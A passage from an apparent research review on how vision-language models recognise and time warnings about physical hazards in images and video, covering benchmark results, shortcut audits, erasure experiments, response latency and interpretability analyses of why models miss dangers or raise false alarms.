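GPT-4o missed only 2% of the emergencies in Choi and colleagues' test but about 80% of the unsafe chat cases in MSSBench. The questions explain part of the difference, since Choi and colleagues asked directly about danger. The pictures may explain more of it. A model that reacts to the look of danger would miss the danger when someone proposes to run at a cliff edge with a fine view, and would give a false alarm over a storm on a cinema screen. Neither study tests this explanation directly. A more direct test would remove the hazard and leave the rest of the scene unchanged, as researchers have done by erasing road users from dashcam video.

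Models that control robots also react partly to appearances. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) tracked signals inside three such models during videos in which a hazard led to visible harm. Signals in the parts that process images and language rose as the harm approached, but only about a third of the effect remained after controlling for movement and changes in the picture. In one model, GROOT N1.7, the language part still reacted unusually after the harm began, so visual change doesn't fully explain the response.

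### Can training improve the judgement?

Danger can lie in the combination of a scene and a plan, so He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such combinations in *Guarding with Judgment*. They also replaced the choice between "safe" and "unsafe" with four actions: allowing a request, helping with a warning, asking for something to be checked first, and refusing.

One example uses a picture of a frayed lifting sling. If the user wants to lift something with it, the model should give a warning, but if the user only wants to show it in a lesson with no load, the model can help without one. A model that had only learned that frayed slings are dangerous would give an unnecessary warning about the lesson. A second picture shows a part of the sling with no visible damage. A lifting request still calls for a warning, because the user should check the rest of the sling before using it.

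He and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 20,126 examples of requests and proposed answers. Some examples differ in only one fact, so the model has to learn which differences should change its decision. Before deciding, it writes three short notes on what the evidence shows, what condition affects the help it can give, and how the rules apply.

Training raised the average F1 across the four actions by 31 percentage points for requests and 29 for proposed answers. Of the model's intermediate judgements, recognising when a picture and a request are risky together improved most, from a score of 6% to 53%. Guessing would probably have scored above 6%, so part of this gain may come from learning how to use the labels. The test cases also came from the same process as the training cases. Training clearly helped with this kind of decision, but the model was still far from reliable on its central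 task.

### Reading about danger and watching it

Models are better at recognizing danger than their performance on pictures suggests. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) turned American hospital injury reports into 319 written scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly chose the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average.

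The researchers also used Google's video generator, Veo 3, to make 287 short videos based on such reports. In 94, someone could realistically get hurt, and the other 193 were harmless but potentially confusing. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27% lower at recognising risks on video than on text, and GPT-5 scored 40% lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped much less, but Google's models had helped to create both the scenarios and the videos, which may have favoured Gemini.

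Another task was to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini's answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. So a model can describe an accident correctly and still place the moment to act too late.

The models had even more trouble when the danger depended on a robot's limits. They were given a picture of several objects and had to point only to those a robot could handle under a stated rule, such as a maximum load for each arm. They broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Training a robotics model on only 200 examples brought its violation rate below that of every major model tested. All these results date from September 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since.

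Real incidents are often harder to see than these videos, because the camera moves and people block the view. For *EgoSafe*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) staged 250 incidents, including thefts and fights, and filmed them with a phone from a first-person view. They then made 11 altered versions of each clip, for instance with shaking or poor light. For each of the resulting 3,000 clips, a model must answer four linked questions: which objects are important, what goes out of sight, what happened out of sight, and what kind of event it was.

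Chen and colleagues tested models including Qwen3-VL, Gemini and VideoLLaMA 3. The models often described the visible scene well but did much worse when they had to infer what had happened out of sight. The test is useful for comparing description with inference, but it doesn't use matched pairs, so it can't show whether a model would raise a false alarm if the same hidden movement were harmless. The 3,000 clips also contain only 250 separate events.

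### Do the tests measure what they claim?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced the pictures in the MSSBench test with blank ones. The overall accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B barely changed, from 52.29% to 52.27%, because the model had complied with nearly every request even with the original pictures.

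*EviSafe* (2026) describes how a model may also give a correct, safe response without having found the source of the risk, for example because it refuses too readily.

The most thorough check so far is *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026), which audits six benchmarks for ways to predict the right label without judging the scene. In the chat part of MSSBench, a rule that calls a picture unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels gets 82.3% of the cases right. The rule works because Zhou and colleagues took the safe pictures from COCO, a public photograph collection, and most of the unsafe ones from a web search, which returned larger files.

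Barrios and Barrios then selected 88 pairs in which the two pictures matched in size. The table shows the percent correct for seven commercial models and for the size rule.

| Model | Safe cases | Unsafe cases | All chat cases | Size-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.3 | 82.5 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 84.3 | 79.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.5 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
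| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 61.2 | 78.8 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92.5 | 64.2 | 78.3 | 84.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.8 | 63.5 | 74.2 | 71.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81.8 | 49.7 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| Size rule | 93.0 | 71.7 | 82.3 | 50.0 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the size rule on the full set. On the matched pairs, the rule did no better than chance, but the models' scores changed little and several rose, so the models had evidently not been relying on size. Their scores therefore still have some value despite the flaw, though training a model on the full set could teach it to use size as a shortcut. With only 88 matched pairs, differences of up to 4.5 points between the models may be due to chance. The two sources of pictures may also still differ in style.

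The scores also show progress since 2024, although the two tests aren't directly comparable because models in the audit had to give a verdict on safety. Even so, every model did worse on the unsafe cases than on the safe ones, so the wording of the question can't be the only reason models miss dangers that don't look dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

In several other benchmarks, the words reveal much of the answer:

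- In HoliSafe, both members of a pair use the same picture, so only the request can separate them. One model reached an AUC of 0.914 without any picture, and seven of the 14 open models in the audit did better without it.
- In the household part of MSSBench, the two requests in a pair often differ. Among the 150 pairs with identical requests, all 14 models were close to guessing.
- In ASIMOV, an earlier version of Jindal and colleagues' benchmark, the best AUC without a picture was 0.758.
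- In MOSSBench, the section a case belongs to fixes its label. All 300 cases in the harmless section are safe and all 244 in the contrast section are unsafe.

A request that mentions a danger gives the model a legitimate clue, since people do describe dangers in words. But a high score on a benchmark whose requests mention the danger isn't evidence that the model can judge a scene by looking at it.

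The audit found no such cue in *VSCBench* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3,600 pictures and texts that look or read alike but differ in safety. Barrios and Barrios used a part of it with 250 requests, each paired with three safe and three unsafe pictures. The best open model, Qwen3.5-4B, reached an AUC of 0.873 and labelled 79.2% of the cases correctly. Since the request is the same for all six pictures, the model must have used something in the pictures.

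### Ranking a danger without warning of it

Barrios and Barrios also found that open models often rank two scenes correctly but label them wrongly. Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe picture a higher risk score in 88% of the 600 chat pairs in MSSBench, yet labelled both pictures correctly in only 40%. Random scores would give 50% and 25%. For the two models that ranked best, a better threshold would close between a third and a half of the gap between ranking and labelling. Most of the rest arises because some safe scenes score higher than unsafe scenes from other pairs.

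Users see only a model's answer, not these scores, so the researchers gave Qwen3.5-2B and another small model, LFM2.5-VL-3B, the requests from 150 pairs with no instruction about safety. Three larger models judged whether each answer contained any warning. Qwen3.5-2B warned in 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones, and LFM2.5-VL-3B warned in about a quarter of each. Larger models may do better, but models this small can run on a robot or a cheap camera system.

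In one pair, the user asked for the best camera settings to photograph moving trains. One picture showed a rail yard from above, and in the other the photographer was standing on the track. Both models gave the second picture a higher risk score, and LFM2.5-VL-3B labelled it unsafe. But when they answered the user's question, both recommended camera settings without mentioning the track.

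## Do models warn because of the hazard, and in time?

A warning about a moving hazard has to come early enough to help, and it should be a response to the hazard itself. Ordinary accident footage can't show whether it is. If a model warns as a motorcyclist cuts across a busy junction, it may be reacting to the motorcyclist or to the junction. Matched pairs of still images address part of this problem. Video allows a more direct check, because editing software can now erase the motorcyclist and leave the junction mostly unchanged.

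In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, Vasileva (2026) ran this check on six models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and also compared the timing of their warnings with people's. The study used 925 real clips. Something goes wrong in 666 of them, usually on the road, and the other 259 are harmless.

### People and models watch the same five seconds

For each decision, a model received 31 frames covering the previous five seconds, with nothing from later in the clip and no memory of its earlier answers. It had to decide whether to warn now and rate the risk on a five-step scale from none to critical. The instructions were to warn only if something visible already showed a concrete risk that someone could act on, not for normal traffic. Each model judged 8,011 of these five-second windows. Three people judged 820 of these windows, from 150 hazard clips and 30 harmless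 ones, using the same frames and rules.

Each hazard clip has an onset, the moment at which the dataset's annotators thought the danger first became visible. The timing measure compares the risk rating one second before the onset with the rating half a second after it. For clip *i*, call these ratings *b* and *a*:

$$s_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i>b_i\\ 0.5 & \text{if } a_i=b_i\\ 0 & \text{if } a_i<b_i\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

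Suppose a model's rating rises from low to high in one clip and from none to medium in a second, stays at high in a third, and falls from medium to low in a fourth. The clips score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the model's AUC is their average, 0.625. A model that rated everything "critical" would get 0.5, the same as guessing, even though it would warn about every accident.

The three people scored 0.76, 0.68 and 0.77, an average of 0.73. All six models scored lower, by 0.06 to 0.18. The table gives the models' AUCs on the clips that people also rated, and its other columns cover the full set of clips.

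| Model | Timing AUC | Warnings in harmless windows | Median first warning before the accident | Hazard clips with no warning before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 9% | 2.1 s | 15% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.67 | 7% | 2.0 s | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 16% | 3.4 s | 3% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 0.59 | 9% | 2.3 s | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.56 | 13% | 3.5 s | 7% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 0.56 | 4% | 2.3 s | 52% |

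Models with similar timing AUCs can fail in opposite ways. One second before the onset, Opus 5.5 warned on 57% of the clips and people on 25%. It already rated the risk more than one step higher than people did, which left less room for its rating to rise when the danger appeared. Nemotron warned too rarely. Half a second before impact, it warned on 19% of the clips, compared with 84% for people. Kimi also warned too rarely, at 59%. A different warning threshold wouldn't change the timing AUC, which is calculated from the risk ratings.

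Some of Nemotron's and GLM's low scores may be noise. When Vasileva repeated a tenth of the questions, Astra almost always made the same decision. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means chance, Astra scored 0.93, GLM 0.54 and Nemotron 0.51.

### When does the danger begin?

The three raters often saw trouble before the marked onset, even though they didn't know how each clip ended and the annotators who marked the onsets did. At least two raters were already warning before the onset in 29% of the 120 rated dashcam clips from the main accident collection, but at a comparably early moment in only 10% of harmless clips. Some of Opus 5.5's early warnings may therefore be sensible, even if they are premature according to the label. That can't explain most of the difference, because the raters saw the same frames and warned less than half as often as Opus 5.5.

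The comparison with people is limited because it relies on three unpaid volunteers. Any two of them agreed on whether to warn in 82% of windows, and part of their disagreement may be about how much risk justifies a warning, not just about what they saw. The rater with the lowest AUC scored 0.68, the same as Astra and about the same as Argon. The other four models scored below every rater, so the finding that they do worse than people is fairly secure. For Astra and Argon, it depends on which rater they are compared with. When Vasileva averaged the three people's ratings, the human AUC rose to 0.82, well above every model.

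### Erasing the motorcyclist

The second test asks what the warnings depend on. It works as follows:

1. An automatic rule picks the road user who caused the accident, using the dataset's description and its hand-corrected boxes. A separate vision-language model, which doesn't know the rule's choice, says which road user would have to be absent for the accident not to happen. Vasileva kept the 207 clips on which the two agreed.
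2. An AI video editor erases that road user and fills in the background. The edited footage stops half a second before the accident.
3. The same editor makes a version in which the road user only changes colour, and another in which its instruction is to change nothing. A further copy is converted to the editor's format without any editing.
4. The models judge every version at the same moments.

The main result is the warning rate on the recoloured clip minus the rate on the erased clip. In both clips, the editor changed the same part of the picture and about the same number of pixels, but the motorcyclist is still there in the recoloured one. Comparing the erased clip with the original would be less fair, because AI editing leaves traces that a model might react to.

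Half a second before impact, erasing the road user lowered the warning rate in all six models, by between 16 percentage points (Nemotron) and 62 (Astra). New warnings appeared on at most 7% of clips. Recolouring, editing without changes and converting the file each changed the rate by less than 6 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from chance.

These figures understate the effect, because the editor often failed to remove the road user. Two people compared the original and erased frames in 100 randomly chosen clips. The road user was gone in 81, and in the other 19 it was still visible or had turned into something else. The table shows how many of these clips each model warned on.

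| Model | 81 successful erasures: recoloured | 81 successful erasures: erased | 19 failed erasures: recoloured | 19 failed erasures: "erased" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75 | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 52 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64 | 31 | 13 | 16 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 22 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

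Warnings fell by 17 to 77 percentage points when the erasure succeeded, but when it failed, any drop could be due to chance. In 33 of the 81 successful clips, the editor had also altered something else, usually by removing other vehicles, which could have made the scene look safer. But in the 48 clips where only the target was removed, the drops were about the same size or larger.

The models still gave some warnings after a successful erasure. Vasileva showed a new observer the 100 erased windows, mixed with unedited ones, to find out whether a person would warn too. The observer warned on 13 of the 19 failed erasures and only 6 of the 81 successful ones. Four of those six warnings concerned the car carrying the camera. It had swerved or changed course in the original footage, and with the other vehicle gone it seemed to be heading for a sign or a kerb for no reason. A leftover warning can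 therefore be reasonable, but the observer shared only 3 of Opus 5.5's 25 and 2 of GLM's 31. Across all the erased clips, GLM warned about as often as it had before the onset in the originals, which suggests that it gives warnings at a constant background rate that has little to do with the motorcyclist.

### Why this is better evidence than accuracy

A model that used crowded junctions as a shortcut could score fairly well on ordinary clips. It would do badly on the edited ones, because the junction is still crowded after one motorcyclist is erased. A model that warned all the time would also show no drop in warnings. The test changes the suspected cause while keeping the place, the light and the camera's movement nearly the same, which scoring on unedited clips can't do. The failed erasures show that editing alone doesn't stop the models from warning.

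The test covers two of the three things a model should do if it grasps a threat. The verdict changes when the dangerous fact changes, and mostly stays the same when the colour changes. There is strong evidence that Astra's and Argon's warnings depend on the road user.

The models' silence once the vehicle is gone is weaker evidence that they recognise what makes the road user dangerous. A model that warned whenever a vehicle loomed close ahead would also stop warning when the vehicle was gone. Astra and Argon warned in less than a tenth of harmless windows, so they can't be reacting to every vehicle, but nearness could still explain many of their warnings. A version in which the motorcyclist stays in view and passes safely would separate the two explanations.

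All 207 clips are dashcam footage of accidents that involve another road user, and the selection probably favours cases with an obvious culprit. None of them tests whether a model can recognise intent. The danger from a motorcyclist is visible in the motorcycle's path, but a man planning an attack can stand still with a knife in his pocket. Erasing him from the video would show whether the model had reacted to his presence, but not whether it had recognised his intent, because it might have reacted the same way to any man standing there.

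### Early warnings and false alarms

*Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025), a paper on dashcam warnings, gives the aim as catching as many accidents as early as possible while keeping false alarms under an acceptable limit. This is hard when a model has to watch continuously. In *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 481 clips that lead to an accident and on the 259 harmless clips that Vasileva later reused. Every 0.3 seconds, a model received the last three seconds of video and its own summary of what came before. For a full success, its first warning in a clip had to come between the annotated onset and one second before the accident and name the right source of danger.

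The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this in 20.0% of the dangerous clips. It warned at some point before the deadline in 94% of them, but its first warning fell inside the permitted period in only 31%. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 14%, 80% and 28%. More sensitive models missed fewer hazards, but most of their additional warnings came before the onset. Across all 13 models, the share of clips in which the first warning fell inside the permitted period ranged from 9% to 31%.

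Models with more full successes also tended to raise false alarms on more of the harmless clips, with a correlation of 0.64. Zhao and colleagues conclude that better detection comes only with more false alarms, but their own figures show exceptions, and the tradeoff evidently varies from model to model. On driving clips, Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.7 timed their first warning correctly about equally often, in 13% and 12% of cases, but Gemini 3 Flash raised false alarms on 33% of ordinary drives and Opus 4.7 on 82%.

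The scoring is also severe. Suppose a model wrongly warns at 2% of its checks, and 50 checks come before the onset, which is 15 seconds of video. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one premature warning would be

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$$

and a single one makes the clip a failure. Successive checks share most of their frames, so real mistakes cluster and the true figure would be lower. A working camera faces the same arithmetic, though, with 50 checks every 15 seconds all day.

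The way onsets were annotated makes the scoring even stricter. When the first sign of danger was ambiguous, the annotators marked it later, which shortens the permitted period and makes more warnings count as premature. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) also sets one target moment for each collision warning. Vasileva's raters often warned before the annotated onset, so a test with a single target moment will probably penalize some warnings that a careful passenger would have given.

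Premature labels can't explain the false alarms on harmless clips, which were far worse in driving footage than elsewhere. Opus 4.7 averaged 38.9 warnings per ordinary drive, slightly more than one a second. In footage from homes and fixed cameras, it raised false alarms on 23% of harmless clips and timed its first warning correctly in 56% of dangerous ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a fire or a fall at home looks unusual, whereas the seconds before a crash look like ordinary traffic. That fits the idea that models react to whether a scene looks dangerous, but the models also had much longer to respond in the home clips.

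### One frame is almost enough

In *RiskCueBench*, Luo, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) showed 16 models 1,648 clips of traffic, protests, fires and ships and asked whether trouble was coming. They cut each dangerous clip to stop before the incident, so the models didn't have to choose when to warn. The best model's F1 was 0.69, against 0.98 for people.

The best model's F1 of 0.69 on the traffic clips is only slightly above the 0.67 that a system would get by answering "danger" every time. On the fire clips, that system would score 0.72, and no model got above 0.64. The best model overall, Gemini 3 Flash, raised false alarms on 33% to 42% of the harmless clips, depending on the subject. So these models gave little early warning despite their false alarms.

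The gap between models and people is probably smaller on ordinary footage, because Luo and colleagues chose clips on which five models disagreed, and people had defined the dangerous clips by cues that people could recognise. Vasileva's raters had the harder task of judging moment by moment, which may be why they agreed with each other far less than 98% of the time.

Playing the frames in random order, in reverse or with the two halves swapped changed the models' average F1 by no more than 0.03. The models also did about as well with only the last frame as with the whole clip. They received one frame per second, and the dangerous traffic clips lasted 1.4 seconds on average, so these clips often had very few frames to reorder. But a second run on the traffic clips at ten frames per second gave nearly the same result.

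A single frame can't show whether a scooter is about to clear the car's path or enter it. If a model does as well with the last frame as with the whole clip, it is probably judging by where things are and making little use of how they are moving. Vasileva's results are compatible with this, because erasing a vehicle from the video also removes it from the last frame. Her six models are mostly newer and larger than the ones Luo and colleagues tested, so they may use movement better, but her test doesn't show that they do.

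The models' warnings also got worse as the time between the cue and the incident grew. Scores typically fell from 45–50% at 1 second to 36–44% at 20 seconds, so the models were least able to give the warnings that would leave the most time to act.

### Asking differently, training and waiting

The wording of the question can change more than the threshold. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (*From Sports to Safety*, 2026) cut sports videos at the first sign of an accident, and accident-free ones at their most vigorous moment. They asked models either what mattered most in the scene or whether there was any danger.

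| Model and question | Reported danger before an accident | Reported danger in a safe video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, neutral question | 64% | 28% |
| GPT-5, asked about danger | 67% | 59% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8, neutral question | 59% | 13% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8, asked about danger | 88% | 88% |

When asked about danger, Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, reported it equally often whether or not an accident was coming, so its answer did not help predict accidents. Asking the neutral question led to more missed accidents but distinguished much better between videos with and without a coming accident. Asking about danger was the worse choice with these two models, although it is what anyone setting up a camera system would naturally do.

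Qiu and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on their annotations. With the neutral question, its early warnings rose from 9% to 84% of accident videos, while false alarms rose from 9% to 20%. Lowering the warning threshold would normally add far more false alarms for the same gain. However, the false-alarm figure covers all 448 safe videos, most of which had apparently been used in training. The accident videos also came from searches for words like "injury" and the safe ones from words like "highlights", so the model could have learned differences between the two kinds of upload.

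Another approach is to let the system wait. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Observe Before You Alert*, gave a dashcam model three choices: stay silent, observe or alert. Choosing "observe" postpones the warning and changes how the system samples the next frames, so that it can look more closely at a developing situation. They score the result with a utility that multiplies four things together and takes the fourth root:

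$$U=(M\times R\times P\times T)^{1/4}$$

*M* measures how well the system ranks moments by danger, *R* is the share of dangerous videos in which it alerts, *P* is precision, and *T* is higher for earlier warnings. Because the four are multiplied, a system can't make up for constant false alarms by warning early.

The new system scored 0.488 and the best existing collision predictor 0.475. Both alerted in 88% of dangerous videos. Second-by-second precision was 0.19 for the new system and 0.18 for the existing one, so about four in five of the seconds each flagged for an alert were wrong. A further step merges the flagged seconds into fewer warnings for the driver. The new system did better on 221 clips in which a human driver had taken over from driver-assistance software, catching 89% of the events compared with 74% for the existing predictor. These comparisons are between whole systems,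 so the option to wait may account for only part of the gain.

### The time it takes to answer

Most of these lead times assume that the model answers at once. Zhao and colleagues measured the delay in May 2026. The fastest model they tested, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 seconds per answer. In half of their dangerous clips, the accident came within 3.0 seconds of the onset of danger, and in the road clips the median was 2.2 seconds. Even a model that noticed the danger immediately would usually have warned after the accident.

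Vasileva's models first warned a median of 2.0 to 3.5 seconds before the accident, counting from the last frame they received. A delay like GPT-5.4 mini's would use up all of that time. Newer models and dedicated hardware may be faster, and hazards at home often leave more time. In the smart-home clips that Zhao and colleagues used, the median was 11.9 seconds. In one, an infant climbs the rail of a crib about eight seconds before falling. After the same delay, a parent would have about four seconds to reach the room.

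## Do wrong verdicts come from failing to see or failing to judge?

If a model gives no warning while an infant climbs the rail of a crib, it may have failed to detect the leg over the rail, or it may have detected the leg and still classified the scene as safe. Both errors count as the same miss in an accuracy score, but they need different fixes, since a sharper camera might correct the first but wouldn't help with the second.

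A model that fails to see should also get plain questions about the picture wrong, such as whether the infant's foot is on the rail. Its verdicts should be worse when the important thing is small, blurred or partly hidden, and better when it is given a correct written description. A model that fails to judge should answer the plain questions correctly but still give the wrong verdict, and a description shouldn't help much. The tests described so far offer evidence for both explanations. The commercial models that Jindal and colleagues tested recognised risks much better in text than in video, while the models in Luong and colleagues' test misjudged the driver's phone even with a correct description.

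### Hazards that the models could see

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* tests both seeing and judging on the same pictures. Each of its 60 image pairs has one request and two pictures that differ only in a small region, usually less than 3% of the image. For example, a traffic light turns red, a crack appears in a helmet, or the item on a child's saucer becomes a detergent pod. The model judges whether the picture and the request are safe together. Separately, it answers a yes-or-no question about the edited region, such as whether the light is red.

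| Model | Pairs with both plain answers right | Pairs with both verdicts right | Unsafe pictures judged safe | Of these, hazard seen | Safe pictures judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 51 | 28 | 24 | 19 | 8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 | 15 | 39 | 30 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 23 | 15 | 12 | 22 |

In 61 of the 78 cases where the models judged an unsafe picture to be safe, they answered the plain question correctly. Two newer open models, Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, saw the hazard in 47 of the 56 unsafe pictures they misjudged. Most of Gemma-3's wrong verdicts were false alarms, unlike those of the other two older models.

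Asking whether the light is red directs the model to the light, but the safety question doesn't. A correct answer about the color therefore shows that the model can see the light, but not that the light affected its verdict. The researchers had to look inside the models to find out whether it did.

### Tracing where the verdict forms

In these tests the patches of the image come before the words of the request, and the model produces its answer from the final position in the sequence. Each layer of the network updates a list of numbers, called the activation, at every position. Causal tracing swaps activations between two runs to find the ones that decide the verdict:

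1. Run the model on the safe picture and store its activations.
2. Run it on the unsafe picture, but at one layer and a chosen set of positions, put in the stored activations from the safe run.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how far the verdict has moved towards "safe".

If *P* is the probability the model gives to "safe", the share of the verdict that the swap restores is

$$R=\frac{P_{\text{swapped}}-P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}}-P_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

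Suppose the safe picture scores 0.9 and the unsafe one scores 0.1, rising to 0.7 after the swap. Then *R* is 0.75, so the swapped positions account for most of the verdict at that layer.

The researchers first traced the pairs that the models had judged correctly. In the early layers, swapping the edited region restored 34% to 57% of the verdict on average, while swapping the same number of random patches restored at most 2%. In the middle layers, the text after the image carried most of the verdict. From a layer between 54% and 70% of the way through the network, swapping the final position alone restored more than 90%. The text is identical in both runs, so any difference in its activations must come from the image. Information about the red light therefore travels from the image to the text of the request, and then to the answer.

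In the 59 pairs where a model saw the hazard but judged both pictures safe, the first step of this journey failed. The activations in the edited region changed as much as in the correctly judged pairs, but those of the text changed only 9% to 20% as much under the safety question, compared with 75% to 85% under the plain question. The models seem to have made a mistake similar to that of a guard who knows the traffic rules and could report the red light if asked, but doesn't pay attention to it while deciding whether to cross.

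Based on this, the researchers designed a repair. They estimated which tenth of the image patches would push the text hardest towards an unsafe verdict, and made the text draw on those patches much more heavily. This recovered 32 of the 59 hazards and raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 out of 180. Alternatives such as shifting the threshold or amplifying the whole image recovered at most 18 hazards. Applying the same boost in later layers recovered only one, which is good evidence that the researchers had found the right place. But the repair needs access to a model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't have, and the study traced only yes-or-no verdicts in open models.

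### The worker and the excavator

False alarms may have a different cause. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, examined false warnings that an excavator might strike a worker on a building site. A model might give such a warning because it can't identify the worker or the machine, or can't tell how far apart they are. It might also get these right and still answer "hazard" because workers and excavators usually appeared together in dangerous situations in its training data.

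To separate these possibilities, Zhou used software to remove every worker from real photographs of building sites and then paste in one worker, either close to the excavator or well away from it on roughly the same strip of ground. After checking the results by eye, Zhou kept 355 pairs, along with a version of each scene without a worker. Zhou then asked two models whether the visible worker was close enough to the machine's working zone to be struck.

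The table gives each model's average score, where anything above 0 favours "hazard", and the share of scenes it called hazardous.

| Scene | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.79 (11%) | 4.77 (100%) |
| Worker far from the excavator | 0.69 (76%) | 8.03 (100%) |
| Worker near the excavator | 1.31 (85%) | 9.06 (100%) |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as then moving that worker next to the machine, and InternVL's 3.2 times as much. Qwen called about two-thirds of the far scenes hazardous even in the quarter with the greatest distances.

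Qwen and InternVL both held better information about distance than their answers suggest. Zhou trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell near scenes from far ones. On scenes it hadn't been trained on, the probe's AUC was 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, while the models' own hazard scores reached only 0.68 and 0.63. Zhou concludes that the models see the worker, the machine and the distance, but that a learned association affects the verdict more than the distance does.

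That conclusion fits Qwen better than InternVL. InternVL called every scene hazardous, even those with no worker, so an excavator and a question about danger were enough to produce that answer. Qwen also missed workers, reporting one in only 55% of the far scenes when asked directly. In at least a fifth of the far scenes, then, it must have warned of danger to a worker but answered the direct question by saying no worker was there. Pasting in a traffic cone would also have been a useful test of whether any added object raises the score.

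More importantly, the finding about distance may not hold outside edited pictures. Zhou also used 140 unedited photographs of a worker and an excavator, half of them showing a violation of the safety rule about distance. Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 violations but also 62 of the 70 harmless scenes, so the false alarms were clearly not a product of the editing. But the probe's AUC on these photographs was 0.52, close to guessing. On a real site, the models may not have a usable estimate of the distance, or they may hold it in a form that this probe can't detect.

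Zhou tried several corrections. Switching off eight of the components that move information between positions made Qwen clear more far scenes but also miss more near ones, just as a higher threshold would. Neither switching off single neurons nor pushing the activations away from a pattern associated with false alarms helped much. The one method that worked better than changing the threshold was pushing the activations towards "safe" only when the probe indicated a distant worker. Qwen then cleared 58% of the far scenes while still catching 78% of the near ones, whereas a threshold that caught as many near scenes would have cleared 36% of the far ones. No correction of this kind changed any of InternVL's answers. Using the probe's reading as the verdict would have been more accurate than any of these corrections, though not on unedited photographs.

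### Hazards that the models didn't see

The evidence that models fail to see dangers comes mostly from harder pictures. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household robots doing something dangerous. It counted a visual omission when a model called an obvious danger safe and its explanation left out a key object. In the least serious clips, where nobody would need medical care, the omission rate was 65.5% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 48.0% for GPT-5.1. In life-threatening clips, Qwen3 more often identified the objects but failed to foresee the harm (17.2%). Pu and colleagues suggest that minor hazards are harder to see and grave ones harder to reason about.

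The definitions of these errors produce part of this pattern. A model could make a visual omission only in clips whose danger the annotators had rated easy or moderately hard to recognise, and a reasoning error only in clips with a hidden danger. A model that mentioned the chair in a robot's path but still called the scene safe had made neither error. Leaving an object out of an explanation also doesn't prove that a model didn't see it, since the describers denied seeing weapons right after describing a gun. The split by severity is therefore only a rough guide.

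Pu and colleagues' remedy, HD-Guard, divides the work between two models. A small, fast one labels each frame green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot at once. A yellow label sends a few frames to a larger model, which analyzes the objects, their movement and the relevant physical rules. Meanwhile, the small model keeps labeling frames and can still stop the robot. HD-Guard took 3.1 seconds on average to respond, about half the time one large model took alone.

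Its error rates look very low, with visual omissions at 0.5% in the clips with visible dangers and no reasoning errors. But every video involves danger, and it gave no warning in about 13% of them, so these two categories can't cover all its failures. On a 100-point scale that rewards timely warnings, it scored 24.9, below the 28.4 that InternVL3.5-8B scored on its own. However, it warned too early in only 25% of the videos, compared with 54% for InternVL.

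One of the paper's examples also makes the design look good. When a robot put a sealed plastic container into a microwave, GPT-5.1 identified the objects but approved of how gently the robot had placed them, whereas HD-Guard recognised the risk of an explosion. However, HD-Guard's instructions include a rule that a sealed container in a microwave is dangerous, and it still stopped the robot nearly two seconds after the point of no return.

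Much stronger models still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them with pictures. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. The most common error was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers), followed by miscounting objects (23%). Human annotators did not validate these attributions, though a second AI judge put the visual share at 72%.

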